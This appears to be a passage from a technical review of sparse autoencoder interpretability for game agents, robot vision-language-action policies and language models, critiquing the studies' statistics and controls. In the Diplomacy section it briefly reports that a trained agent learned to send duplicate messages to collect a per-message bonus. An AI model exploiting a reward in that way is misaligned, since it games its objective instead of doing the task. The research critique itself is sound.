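This SAE's extra loss term, with its weight of 0.1, penalises errors in the predicted action scores. Let e be the error in the reconstructed activation. If the action scores are a linear map W of the activation, and the prediction follows the reconstruction, then the two error terms add up to roughly

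‖e‖² + 0.1‖We‖².

An error of size 1 adds 1 to the loss if it leaves the scores unchanged, but 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.5 if it shifts them by 5. Training therefore pushes the SAE more strongly to represent whatever changes the action, even if that makes up a small part of the activation.

This could explain why buckets did better than shapes on the recall curve. The agent outputs a bucket directly, so bucket scores are among the numbers the SAE has to predict. The agent never outputs a shape, because it selects objects by their coordinates. The gap between 1.000 and 0.824 may come from the added loss rather than from the policy. Training the same SAE with the added loss's weight set to zero would test this, but the paper reports no such run.

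The extra loss also doesn't show that the policy uses the features, because in the hidden-rules study a separate linear map predicts the scores without going through the policy. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), which trained SAEs to preserve a language model's output, raises the concern that the model may compute the same output differently once the SAE is in place. It therefore adds a loss that keeps the later layers' activations close to the originals.

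### Diplomacy transcripts and grouped features

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the language model Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a game in which seven players compete for territory and negotiate through messages. The agent earned reward mainly for gaining supply centres, the territories that count towards winning, plus a small bonus for each message it sent.

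The SAE was trained on activations from a different language model, Gemma 3 27B. Yan and colleagues ran Gemma on the transcripts of the agent's games and recorded which of the SAE's 262,000 features fired on the agent's text. The features therefore describe what the agent wrote and can't show whether the agent's network stores concepts in superposition.

The Diplomacy study used 900 games from a successful run to look for features whose activity rose or fell over 25 training steps. A language model described each feature from examples and rated how interesting and coherent it was. Many of the descriptions were correct, but the features were uninformative on their own, so a language model grouped features with similar descriptions. One group of four features, related to Napoleon, royal titles and empire, captures the agent's growing habit of writing like an emperor when playing as France.

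The filter before grouping used the interest rating instead of the coherence rating, so a feature with several meanings could still join a group. The group's description would then leave out the feature's other meanings, but the group's activations would still include them.

### How single and grouped features fared

To test a hypothesis such as "imperial language increases with training", the researchers showed language models one passage from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. They counted a hypothesis as significant if it improved the answers at p < 0.05. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment also judged whether hypotheses were helpful and whether they were interpretable. The researchers also tested hypotheses that a language model wrote from summaries of the games.

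| Source of hypotheses | Significant in the automated test | Rated helpful | Rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 85% | 83% |
| Single features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 63% | 72% |
| Summaries of games | 3 of 14 (21%) | 90% | 86% |

Grouping seems to account for most of the difference in success rate between single and grouped features. Filtering out uninteresting features raised the success rate of single features, but it remained below that of groups. Groups built without the filter did about as well as those built with it.

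The automated test measures the fit between a description and a passage better than it measures change during training. For a behaviour said to increase, the late passage came from text on which the feature had fired, while the early passage was random. A judge could therefore pick the right passage by matching it to the description, even if the behaviour was equally common throughout training. When the researchers drew both passages at random, the average gain for feature hypotheses was 7.0 points instead of 8.0, so this may not matter much on average. They also pooled three models' answers on the same 50 pairs. Those answers aren't independent, so the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence.

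The test selects passages on which any feature in the group fires, so false alarms can accumulate across the group, as in the hidden-rules study. Requiring at least two features to fire would help if their errors were independent. In that case, if each of four features fired on 80% of true cases and 5% of others, at least one would fire on 99.8% of true cases and 18.5% of others, while at least two would fire on 97.3% of true cases and 1.4% of others.

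People found the hypotheses harder to use than the language models did. In a second study, 32 volunteers gave 277 answers to the same kind of question, covering 18 hypotheses. Seven of the 12 hypotheses from grouped features improved accuracy, compared with one of the six from summaries. "Spheres of sovereignty", which describes phrases such as "my territory" and "your domain", raised accuracy by 52 points. A hypothesis about foreign-language diplomacy lowered it by 28 points, although a similar one had raised the language models' accuracy by 34. Several of the passages shown to volunteers contained no foreign language.

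These figures are rough because each hypothesis received at most about 15 answers on average, so one answer could change its score by seven points or more. The paper describes a comparison on matching pairs, but every reported gain equals the accuracy minus about 48%, which suggests a single baseline for all hypotheses.

Single features can still be useful. Yan and colleagues compared the successful run with one that failed to improve. A classifier using 20 features could distinguish the runs starting at about step 6, while their rewards separated only at step 9. Most of the signal came from one feature, for correctly ending a phase of the game.

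Grouping features can also hide a useful distinction. The agent learned to send duplicate messages, which earned the message bonus, and also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A single group for "repeats itself" would not show that the repetition had spread from a rewarded action to an unrewarded one.

### The 14.2% gain

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the behaviours they found would help an agent play. They used the original Qwen3 model, without any Diplomacy training, and added ten behaviours to its instructions, with three example messages or diary entries for each. Only the player controlling France received the additions. The average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65.

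The researchers report t = 2.91 and p = 0.006 for ten games with the additions and ten without. But their means and spreads give t = 2.91 only with 20 games in each condition. With ten, t is about 2.06 and p is roughly 0.05, so the evidence for an improvement is much weaker than reported.

Even if the gain is real, its cause is unclear. Two of the ten behaviours, focusing on Germany and taking calculated risks, match hypotheses that came from the game summaries, not the SAE. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test the behaviours separately. They also didn't compare the additions with an equally long set of ordinary Diplomacy advice, so the example texts alone may have helped. The experiment shows at most that the list was useful to a player, and a list drawn from polysemantic features could be useful too.

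## Robot policies: features that follow a movement instead of a situation

Most robot policies that researchers have studied with SAEs learned by copying demonstrations and had no reward to predict. They matter here because they are the largest control policies on which researchers have tested SAE features by intervention. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five vision-language-action models (VLAs) with 450 million to 7 billion parameters, compared with fewer than 880,000 in a Ms. Pac-Man agent. Some developers now train VLAs by reinforcement learning. The paper cites SimpleVLA-RL as an example but doesn't study it.

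This research often uses two policies, OpenVLA and π0.5. OpenVLA outputs each action as seven tokens, and each token selects one of 256 steps (bins) on a scale, such as how far to move sideways. π0.5 has a vision-language backbone, which processes the camera images and the instruction, and a separate action expert, which outputs 50 future actions at a time as continuous numbers. Most tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove.

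### Describing a feature by its inputs or by its effect

A feature can be described by what the situations that activate it have in common (an input-side description) or by how the policy's actions change when someone strengthens or ablates it (an output-side description). DuPlessie described feature 63 in Ms. Pac-Man by the screens that activate it and by its effect on the joystick scores.

Whether a feature counts as polysemantic can depend on whether it is described by its inputs or its output. Suppose a feature fires when the gripper is above a bowl, a drawer handle or a stove knob, and always makes the gripper close. Its inputs are three unrelated objects, but its output is a single motor command.

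Feature 480 in OpenVLA is a similar case from a real policy. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* examined the 30 rollouts in which each feature was most active. For feature 480, 29 of the 30 were failures, and they came from four tasks. Whenever it activated strongly, the arm was nearly motionless close to the object it had to move.

That still describes only what activates the feature. The SAE's input came from OpenVLA's first layer, averaged over the positions that represent the camera image, so the feature may represent how the scene looks when the arm stalls rather than a command to hold still. Only an intervention could distinguish these possibilities. A vision-language model also described features one task at a time. When these descriptions were used to identify held-out clips on which the features were active, the average score was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions and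 0.5 for chance. Since each description covers one task, the score doesn't show that a single description fits a feature in all four tasks.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* named features from a list of concepts fixed in advance, which included both facts about the scene ("bowl grasped") and the policy's next move ("arm moves along +x"). A feature kept its name only if the concept was true on at least 90% of its activations in new rollouts. For OpenVLA, these rollouts included a task that the researchers had not used to train the SAE or choose the names. No OpenVLA neuron passed this test, and neither did any feature of an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the network.

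The researchers then clamped features at a high value while the simulated robot moved. In OpenVLA, the robot moved as the features' names predicted for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while clamping other features barely moved the arm.

In π0.5, strengthening a movement feature pushed the arm opposite to the direction in the feature's name, even though the name correctly describes how the arm moves when the feature fires. Clamping the "+x" feature cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while clamping random features gave a share of 48%. Directions from linear probes showed the same reversal, so the researchers attribute it to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, not to the SAE.

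Describing a feature by its effect on the policy's output therefore requires an intervention, because the feature's correlation with the next movement can have the opposite sign from its effect. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, scored features by how well their activations predict the policy's future actions. The "+x" feature could score well on this measure even though its effect is reversed. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is associative.

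### How common movement features are

Mai and colleagues used this score and six other measures to sort the SAE features of seven robot policies into three groups. Memorized features fire only in particular episodes or scenes. Reactive features follow the current phase of a task, such as grasping or lifting, across many episodes. Predictive features carry information about future states or actions. In the action-producing parts of three VLAs, 47–63% of the classified features were reactive, 37–52% were memorized and fewer than 1% were predictive. These figures are rough because a classifier trained on a hand-labelled sample sorted the features into groups.

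Swann and colleagues had earlier classed at most one in ten VLA features as general. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* attributes this low share to their method, which averaged the activation over every position in a frame before training the SAE. This average mixes the positions that hold the coming action with the far more numerous image positions. Estimates of how many features follow a movement therefore depend heavily on which activations the SAE is trained on.

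Grant and colleagues found by ablation that some of their features encode general movements and "lack a clean semantic reading". Their labelling method could easily hide this, because it compares each feature's activity in tasks that contain a concept with its activity in tasks that don't, and so labels features by whole tasks instead of moments. If most bowl tasks require lowering the arm steeply, a feature for that movement could get the label "bowl".

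The training demonstrations add another ambiguity because each object stood in roughly the same place, so "reach for the soup" and "reach for this spot" nearly always occurred together. As in the toy model, an SAE can efficiently represent such a pair as one feature. Grant and colleagues argue that steering a single feature can't separate the two.

The researchers instead copied whole activations, recording them from the last two layers of π0.5's action expert during task A and inserting them while the policy faced task B. The resulting actions matched task A's path 99.6% of the time. In tests on a physical robot, the researchers moved task A's object 10–15 cm, and the arm still reached for the old spot in all 50 trials.

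This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the output map follows the last layer. Inserting that layer's complete activation therefore largely fixes the actions, whatever the activation represents. Grant and colleagues cite stronger evidence from behavioural tests, in which moving the objects slightly cut OpenVLA's success to 0% on every LIBERO task. This suggests that OpenVLA depends on positions.

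### The replacement test

The replacement test checks an assumption behind interventions on SAE features, that the SAE captures what the policy uses. At every step of a rollout, researchers replace a layer's activation h with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, let the remaining layers compute the action, and measure how often the robot completes the task.

Grant and colleagues trained SAEs that reproduced 87–96% of the variance in the original OpenVLA's activations (R² of 0.87–0.96). When these reconstructions replaced the activations, the policy completed 0% of its tasks at every layer except the last. OpenVLA-OFT, a version that outputs continuous numbers instead of bins, kept a success rate of 99.2%. Another comparison in the same paper gives 80% for this version, so the higher figure may come from a favourable setting.

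*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* reports the same contrast with its own SAEs. The table gives averages over four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Layer | Variance reproduced | Success, original activation | Success, SAE's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
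| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 (last) | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

Both groups attribute the problem to the bins. A small error can change which bin has the highest score, and each of the seven tokens depends on the ones before it, so errors build up within an action and then over the rollout. Failed OpenVLA rollouts typically ended with near-zero actions. The arm stopped, the camera image stopped changing, and nothing prompted the policy to act differently.

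The bins may not be the whole explanation. Moving to a neighbouring bin changes an action by only 1/256 of its range, which is no worse than a small error in a continuous output. The SAE's reconstruction must cause larger jumps or lose information. Only 3.1% of the SAE's features were live at layer 16, even though it reproduced 99.9% of the variance. This could happen if a few directions account for almost all the variance but have little to do with the action. The SAE could then reproduce them well and still lose the information needed to control the arm.

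R² can also be high despite an error made before training. When Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 planned actions, R² stayed above 0.95, but the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The average no longer distinguished approaching an object from gripping it.

The replacement test affects how to read ablation results. When OpenVLA runs on the SAE's reconstruction of its activations, its success rate is 0% at most layers, whether or not a feature has been removed. Every feature at those layers therefore looks essential if the ablated run is compared with the original policy, but useless if it is compared with a run on the intact reconstruction.

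Both robot studies avoid this by keeping the original activation and subtracting only the feature's contribution:

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

Here Dec is the decoder, z is the code, and z′ is the code with the feature set to zero. If no feature is removed, h′ equals h and the policy acts normally, so any change in behaviour comes from removing the feature, not from the SAE's reconstruction error.

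However, whatever the SAE failed to reproduce also stays in h, so if the SAE captured only part of a concept, the policy can still use the rest. Grant and colleagues found that ablating a single feature had no effect in 28% of combinations of concept and task for the policy SmolVLA and in 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. They attribute this to several features sharing a concept, but an SAE that partly missed the concept would produce the same result. When an ablation has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the feature's label is wrong.

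### Matching features to events

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* uses events in the robot's movement, such as reaching an object or releasing it, to pick out features worth testing. The method has four steps.

1. The researchers record 50 rollouts per task and train SAEs on them. The limit of 64 active features is an average over a batch, so a complex moment can use more features than a simple one.
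2. An algorithm reduces the path of the gripper to a few points, such that straight lines between them stay within a set distance of the real path. This gives about four to seven key moments per rollout, chosen without looking at the SAE.
3. Within each task, the method groups key moments by camera image, gripper position and state, and progress through the rollout. It keeps groups that appear in at least half of the task's rollouts.
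4. Each feature gets a score for how well its activity in the five steps before and after a key moment fits one of three shapes: a brief pulse, a step up or a step down. Subtracting the average activity first keeps constantly active features from scoring well.

The researchers then ablated the highest-scoring features one at a time. For comparison, they also ablated random live features and the features with the highest average activity near the events. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

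| Layer | No ablation | Features matched to events | Most active near events | Random live features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, matching features to events found more important features than looking at activity alone. In the action expert, nearly any highly ranked feature was essential, so matching features to events added nothing. Individual features in the backbone made little difference.

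The final ranking averages each feature's score over all the events in a group of tasks, so it tends to rank features that change at many kinds of events above features that follow only one kind. For example, if there are 40 events, a feature that scores 1.0 on ten grasps and 0 on everything else averages 0.25, and ranks below a feature that scores 0.4 on every event.

The next experiment fits this account. The researchers took the best feature for each of 30 sampled events and ablated or weakened it on the event's original task and on a different task. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points on the original task and 17.3 on the other. In the action expert, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points, respectively. The researchers suggest that the features contribute to movements shared by many tasks, such as reaching and grasping. But ablating a feature that the network needs to function at all would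 also do similar damage on every task.

A comparison with other directions supports this doubt. In the last layer of the action expert, weakening a selected SAE feature cut the success rate from 99.0% to 77.0%. A change of the same size along a principal component, one of the directions in which the activations vary most, cut it to 79.5%, and one along the best-scoring of 64 random directions cut it to 89.0%. So about half of the drop from weakening the feature may come from disturbing this layer at all.

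Success rates also don't show which movement the policy lost, so the researchers measured how high the arm lifted a bowl. Amplifying one event-matched feature by half raised the bowl 0.9 cm higher than usual and 2.2 cm higher than amplifying a random feature did. When they replaced the instruction with an unrelated one, the same amplification didn't raise the bowl. The feature adjusts a lift that is already under way, so "lift the bowl" would be the wrong description of its effect on the output.

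### Retraining the SAE with other seeds

A feature's apparent meaning may depend on the random starting weights of its SAE. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* tested this by training three SAEs with different seeds on the last layer of OpenVLA and three on the last layer of the action expert. The SAEs reproduced almost the same share of variance across seeds (99.50–99.51% for OpenVLA and 96.02–96.08% for the action expert).

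When the researchers matched features by decoder direction, any two SAEs trained from different random starts shared at most two of their five highest-ranked features, and sometimes none. In a separate test on OpenVLA, they kept the same SAE and resampled the rollouts, and the top five typically stayed the same. The random start therefore affected the top five more than the choice of rollouts did.

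The rankings as a whole still agreed well, with correlations of about 0.9. A feature in one SAE's top five may come eighth in another, or the other SAE may split its direction among several features. Ablating top-ranked features in each of the three action-expert SAEs also lowered success by 67 to 89 points on average, on starting positions the researchers had not used to select the features.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* found more agreement between two OpenVLA SAEs trained from different random starts, which shared 81–83% of their named features. This test is easier to pass because a feature only has to appear in both SAEs, rather than rank in the top five of both.

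If a feature fires in two unrelated scenes, retraining the SAE with new seeds or training a larger one can show whether the scenes ever get separate features.

### One function with many effects

A feature with a single role can also have different effects in different situations. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied this in the language model Gemma 2 2B. They call a feature value-like if it is tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in, and pointer-like if it is tied to an operation on whatever the context supplies. In one of their tasks, a random sequence of words appears twice, and the model has to continue the second copy by repeating the word that came next in the first. A feature that helps with this copying might favour "enlarged" in one prompt and a different word in the next.

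The researchers ablated each feature in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's scores for possible next words. They measured each change against the SAE's reconstruction with no feature ablated, so the reconstruction error was the same on both sides. The changes rarely pointed in one consistent direction. They mostly scattered for pointer-like features, while for value-like features they were more often confined to a few directions, though usually more than one.

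Robot policies may have similar features. A feature for "move towards the target" would push the arm left in one scene and right in another. It would look polysemantic in a list of its effects, even though they all follow the same rule.

### When one effect means one concept

Three kinds of feature are therefore easy to confuse:

| What the feature stands for | Situations that activate it | Effect when strengthened |
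|---|---|---|
| A motor command, such as "close the gripper" | Many, unrelated | Always the same |
| A function, such as "move towards the target" | Many, unrelated | Depends on the scene |
| Two concepts that need the same action | Two, unrelated | Always the same |

Clamping a feature can distinguish a motor command from a function, but not from two merged concepts. The decoder adds the same direction to the activation regardless of what normally makes the feature fire. If that direction closes the gripper, clamping will close it whether the feature means "close the gripper" or combines "above a bowl" with "at a drawer handle".

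Evidence that a feature follows a movement has to come from the inputs it fires on, and recall is the most useful measure. Suppose the gripper closes in 1,000 frames: 100 over bowls, 100 at drawer handles and 800 over other objects. A feature that fires only over bowls and at handles has 100% precision for "close the gripper" but only 20% recall. A feature for the motor command itself should also fire in most of the other 800 frames, including scenes that the researchers didn't use to name it. Low recall doesn't prove that two concepts have merged, since the command may have split into several features, as seems to happen in chess. If so, the other features should divide up the remaining frames by how the gripper closes rather than by object.

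A consistent effect is also stronger evidence of a motor command in some layers than in others. In the layer studied in Ms. Pac-Man, a feature's effect could not vary. OpenVLA's last layer is nearly as close to the output, so a consistent effect in that last layer is weak evidence. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* clamped features at OpenVLA's layer 20, and the dozen or so layers after it could have changed the effect from scene to scene. Its results for 12 motion concepts are therefore better evidence that some features work as motor commands.

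A single feature for both "release the object over the basket" and "let go after a missed grasp" is enough if the goal is only to open the gripper. Diagnosing a failure requires separate features, because the robot makes the same movement when the task is nearly finished and when it has gone wrong.

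## Controls that test whether a single-concept score can be trusted

A claim that a policy has separate features for a finished task and a missed grasp is only as reliable as the score that supports it. Researchers developed most of these scores on language models, and several groups have since tested the scores' reliability on language models or artificial data.

### Automated scoring

Precision and recall need a label for every input, and most SAE features match no existing label. Automated interpretability scoring avoids the need for existing labels by using two language models. The first reads the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and describes what they share. The second uses that description to predict where the feature fires in new text, and the score increases with the accuracy of its predictions.

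The predictions can take several forms. In simulation, the second model estimates the feature's strength at every word, and the score is the correlation between the estimated and true strengths. Detection takes less compute because the model only picks out the passages in which the feature fires. In fuzzing, the model is given passages with some words marked and judges whether the marked words activate the feature.

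A description can predict a feature's activity well on the test passages even if the feature has two meanings. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one word in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 words has a 90% chance of containing neither. The description "Socrates" then gets a perfect score, and so does any other description that predicts the feature won't fire on those words. Feature 63 in Ms. Pac-Man fires on 0.56% of frames, so there is a 57% chance that it fires on none of 100 random frames.

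### Networks that never learned anything

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether scores drop when the network has learned nothing. They compared trained Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random versions of each. One version had the weights from before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the tables that convert words to vectors and back. As a control, they kept the trained weights but fed the model a fresh random vector for every word, which removes all regularity from the input.

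One study trained TopK SAEs on trained and random versions of models of different sizes, with k = 32 and 64 times as many features as dimensions, and scored 100 randomly chosen features per SAE by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

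One explanation the researchers consider is that language is already sparse and a random network preserves much of that structure. A rare word produces a rare vector, which remains distinct after multiplication by random matrices, so an SAE can find it and a language model can describe it. They measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but tended to stay low in random ones, where features mostly followed one or a few words. Such a feature may well be monosemantic, in which case its high score is correct, but the score doesn't show that training produced the feature.

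Games may behave differently. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extract meaningful structure much better from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues, who cite this result, suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the data. Agents that read a screen probably fall somewhere in between. Norton's Atari agents learned on top of random convolutional layers, so those layers must preserve a good deal of information about what is on the screen and where. An SAE trained on an untrained Ms. Pac-Man agent could plausibly have a feature for "Ms. Pac-Man is in the top-right corner", but is very unlikely to have one for a plan.

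### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the autoencoder rather than the network. They first made artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known concept directions, with about 20 concepts present at a time. They then trained SAEs on these activations, with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time.

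When all concepts were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of the three, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. It averages its limit on active features over a batch, as do the SAEs in the event-matching study of OpenVLA and π0.5. Plain TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some concepts were far more common than others, as in real networks, every type explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them for the most common concepts.

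The Ms. Pac-Man and Sokoban SAEs use plain TopK, which is reassuring. The artificial task is also harder than the Ms. Pac-Man task in one respect, since it has 32 directions per dimension, while DuPlessie's SAEs have four features per dimension.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B, keeping some parts of each SAE at or near their random starting values. In one version, the decoder directions stayed fixed. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. In a third, the encoder directions stayed fixed, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. If the scores measured what an SAE learns, these restricted SAEs should have scored far worse than fully trained ones.

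| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a labelled concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A partly random SAE has more room to learn than its name may suggest. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any concept direction at right angles to that start. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction rarely reaches 0.1. An SAE with a fixed decoder can also still learn when each feature should fire. The results show that the scores hardly fall when an SAE loses much of its freedom to learn, but they don't show that trained features are meaningless.

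A search over many directions will find some that work by luck, so a feature chosen for its large effect should beat the best direction from an equally long random search. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, ran this control on SAEs with 192 features, trained on policies for a bargaining game and for Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids. They selected learned directions for steering each policy and compared them with random directions given the same selection budget. In bargaining, the selected directions had nearly as much effect as steering the action scores directly. In Goofspiel, they had less effect than the strongest random control.

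### Audits of the benchmarks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for language-model SAEs. Chanin reran each test five times on the same SAE, tracked the scores during training, and compared some of them with the ground truth on synthetic data.

Repeated automated scoring gave a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. Two SAEs need to differ by about 0.016 for a single comparison to be reliable, so the gap of 0.03 in the table above is probably real, although this threshold ignores variation from retraining the SAE. Chanin couldn't compare automated scoring with the truth, because artificial concepts have no descriptions in words. The low noise shows only that the score is repeatable.

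Two ablation tests did badly. One, targeted probe perturbation, removes the features that matter most to a classifier for one concept and checks whether classifiers for related concepts still work. With 50 features removed, the standard deviation across reruns was 23% of the score. With 500 removed, the score fell as the SAE trained, which would imply that training made the SAE worse. The second test, which tries to remove a misleading association from a classifier, showed the same decline.

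The most reliable test used small groups of features to detect labelled concepts, with 113 datasets instead of the original five. But even this test did not reliably rank similar SAEs. When Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants beyond noise.

Mencattini and colleagues' measure P requires the true concepts, which nobody knows for a real network, so they derived a condition that any practical substitute should meet. In theory, the lowest achievable polysemanticity cannot fall when the limits on rate (active features) and distortion (reconstruction error) tighten. They therefore looked at pairs of SAEs in which the first had no more active features and no more reconstruction error than the second, and strictly less of at least one. A valid metric should never rate the first SAE as less polysemantic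 than the second, whereas a random metric would do so half the time.

| Metric | Violations, TopK SAEs | Violations, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scoring | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| Absorption | 48.0% | 76.6% |
| Feature splitting | 44.1% | 41.1% |
| Concept detection from few features | 35.1% | 70.9% |

These are four of the nine metrics they compared, all on SAEs for Gemma. None clearly passed, and automated scoring, the most expensive, did worst.

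However, the condition is too strict for individual SAEs. Suppose two TopK SAEs have the same k, but one is fully trained and the other has barely started training. They have the same rate, but the trained one has lower distortion, so the condition requires it to be at least as polysemantic. But the barely trained one's directions are still nearly random and line up with no concept, so its P is close to 1. If training brings the directions closer to the concepts, the true measure violates the condition. Like the trade-off it comes from, the condition holds only for the best possible SAE at each limit. Mencattini and colleagues describe their audit as evidence of misalignment, not as a definitive measurement of interpretability.

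### Hidden polysemanticity in dominant features

Zhang and Wang argue that researchers should judge an SAE's features as a set. The set should form a basis of "atomic interpretable units" that researchers can assign responsibility to in an explanation without breaking them down further. This gives five criteria: one concept per feature, one feature per concept, no missing concepts, no dead features, and few active features per input.

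An SAE's average score gives each feature equal weight, although a few features account for much of the activation. Zhang and Wang therefore ranked features by dominance, which is a feature's share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. They also changed the scoring so that a judge reads a feature's description and ranks three passages by activation, one each with low, medium and high activation. Guessing gets the order right one time in six. In a check on 80 artificial features, this method always scored the correct description higher than one with the high and medium activations swapped. Scoring based on whether a feature fires did so for at most 22 of them.

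The evaluation covered more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 features. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8%, against 64.1% for the rest. The gap was about five points for TopK SAEs and absent for two of the seven SAE types. The overall difference is small, and a judge may also fail because a concept is hard to describe. But dominant features also did worse in 210 SAEs trained on artificial data, where the researchers could check without a judge whether each feature fired within a single concept.

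This matters for Ms. Pac-Man because DuPlessie looked for interpretable features in the middle of the frequency range. A few features that fire on most frames probably account for a large share of the activation, so a study that excludes them can describe many clean features while explaining little of the layer's activation.

Dominant features were also more often redundant. Zhang and Wang call one form of redundancy "sharding", in which two features have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia, one feature fired 316 times, on "the", and another fired 57 times, on possessives such as "whose". They fired together only seven times, yet adding either direction to the activation raised the score of the same next word by a similar amount. An agent's SAE could likewise have a separate feature for each situation that calls for the same motor command.

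### Steering with well-chosen features

Some SAE features do well on AxBench, a demanding test of how well a method makes a language model include a given concept in its answers while staying fluent and following instructions. In the original results, SAE features did worse than simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that those results understated how well SAE features can do, because the features were labeled automatically and not selected for the task.

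They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic. They matched features to tags with a calibrated F1 score, which reweights false alarms so that scores for rare and common labels are comparable. With their settings, a false alarm for a tag on 1% of posts counts about ten times as much as in ordinary F1. This suits a test for single concepts because if a feature has a second meaning, it produces false alarms. They also chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas the original study used the same strength for all of them.

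On several forums, the selected features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but prompting did better. The selected features also beat random ones when both kept their old automatic labels, so selection helped in addition to labelling.

Each SAE had about 131,000 features, and the researchers kept at most 50 matches between a feature and a tag. The results are therefore good evidence that some features have a dependable meaning and effect, but little evidence about typical features. They also weaken the case against SAEs, since a low average score may partly reflect poor descriptions.

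### A procedure for one feature of an agent

These findings suggest an order for testing a feature such as feature 63, starting with the checks that need no new training.

1. Sample the feature's activations at every strength, with at most one frame per game, and add frames on which it is silent. If a second concept accounts for 2% of the activations, 149 randomly chosen ones have a 95% chance of including it. The strongest examples alone offer no such guarantee.
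2. Cluster the activating frames by which units of the layer drive the feature, as in the neuron-embedding method. Do the same for random features with a similar firing rate, because clustering algorithms find groups in almost any data.
3. Ablate the feature within each cluster. Subtract only its own contribution, since the replacement test showed that an SAE's full copy can disable a policy. Ablate random features of similar strength too, a control that *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* proposes for a network that forecasts market volatility. With 19 random features, the tested one has to beat them all to reach p = 0.05.
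4. Repeat the first three steps on states the agent avoids, because its habits can hide a merged pair of concepts. Games by other agents can supply such states, as can forced moves.
5. Compare the feature with the best single unit and a linear probe on the same frames, using calibrated F1. In Xiao and Wilson's language-model tests, single coordinates detected labels better than SAE features in all 18 settings. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* makes a similar comparison with existing probing methods when data are scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or shifted.
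6. Retrain the SAE with new seeds, and once with a fixed random decoder. If the two clusters get separate features, compare their decoder directions. Similar directions suggest sharding, and different ones suggest that the first SAE merged two concepts.
7. Train an SAE on an untrained copy of the agent, using the same frames. If it has an equally good feature, the concept may come from the screen rather than from learning. Heap and colleagues found that randomised versions of the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the original starting weights did, so they make the stricter control.

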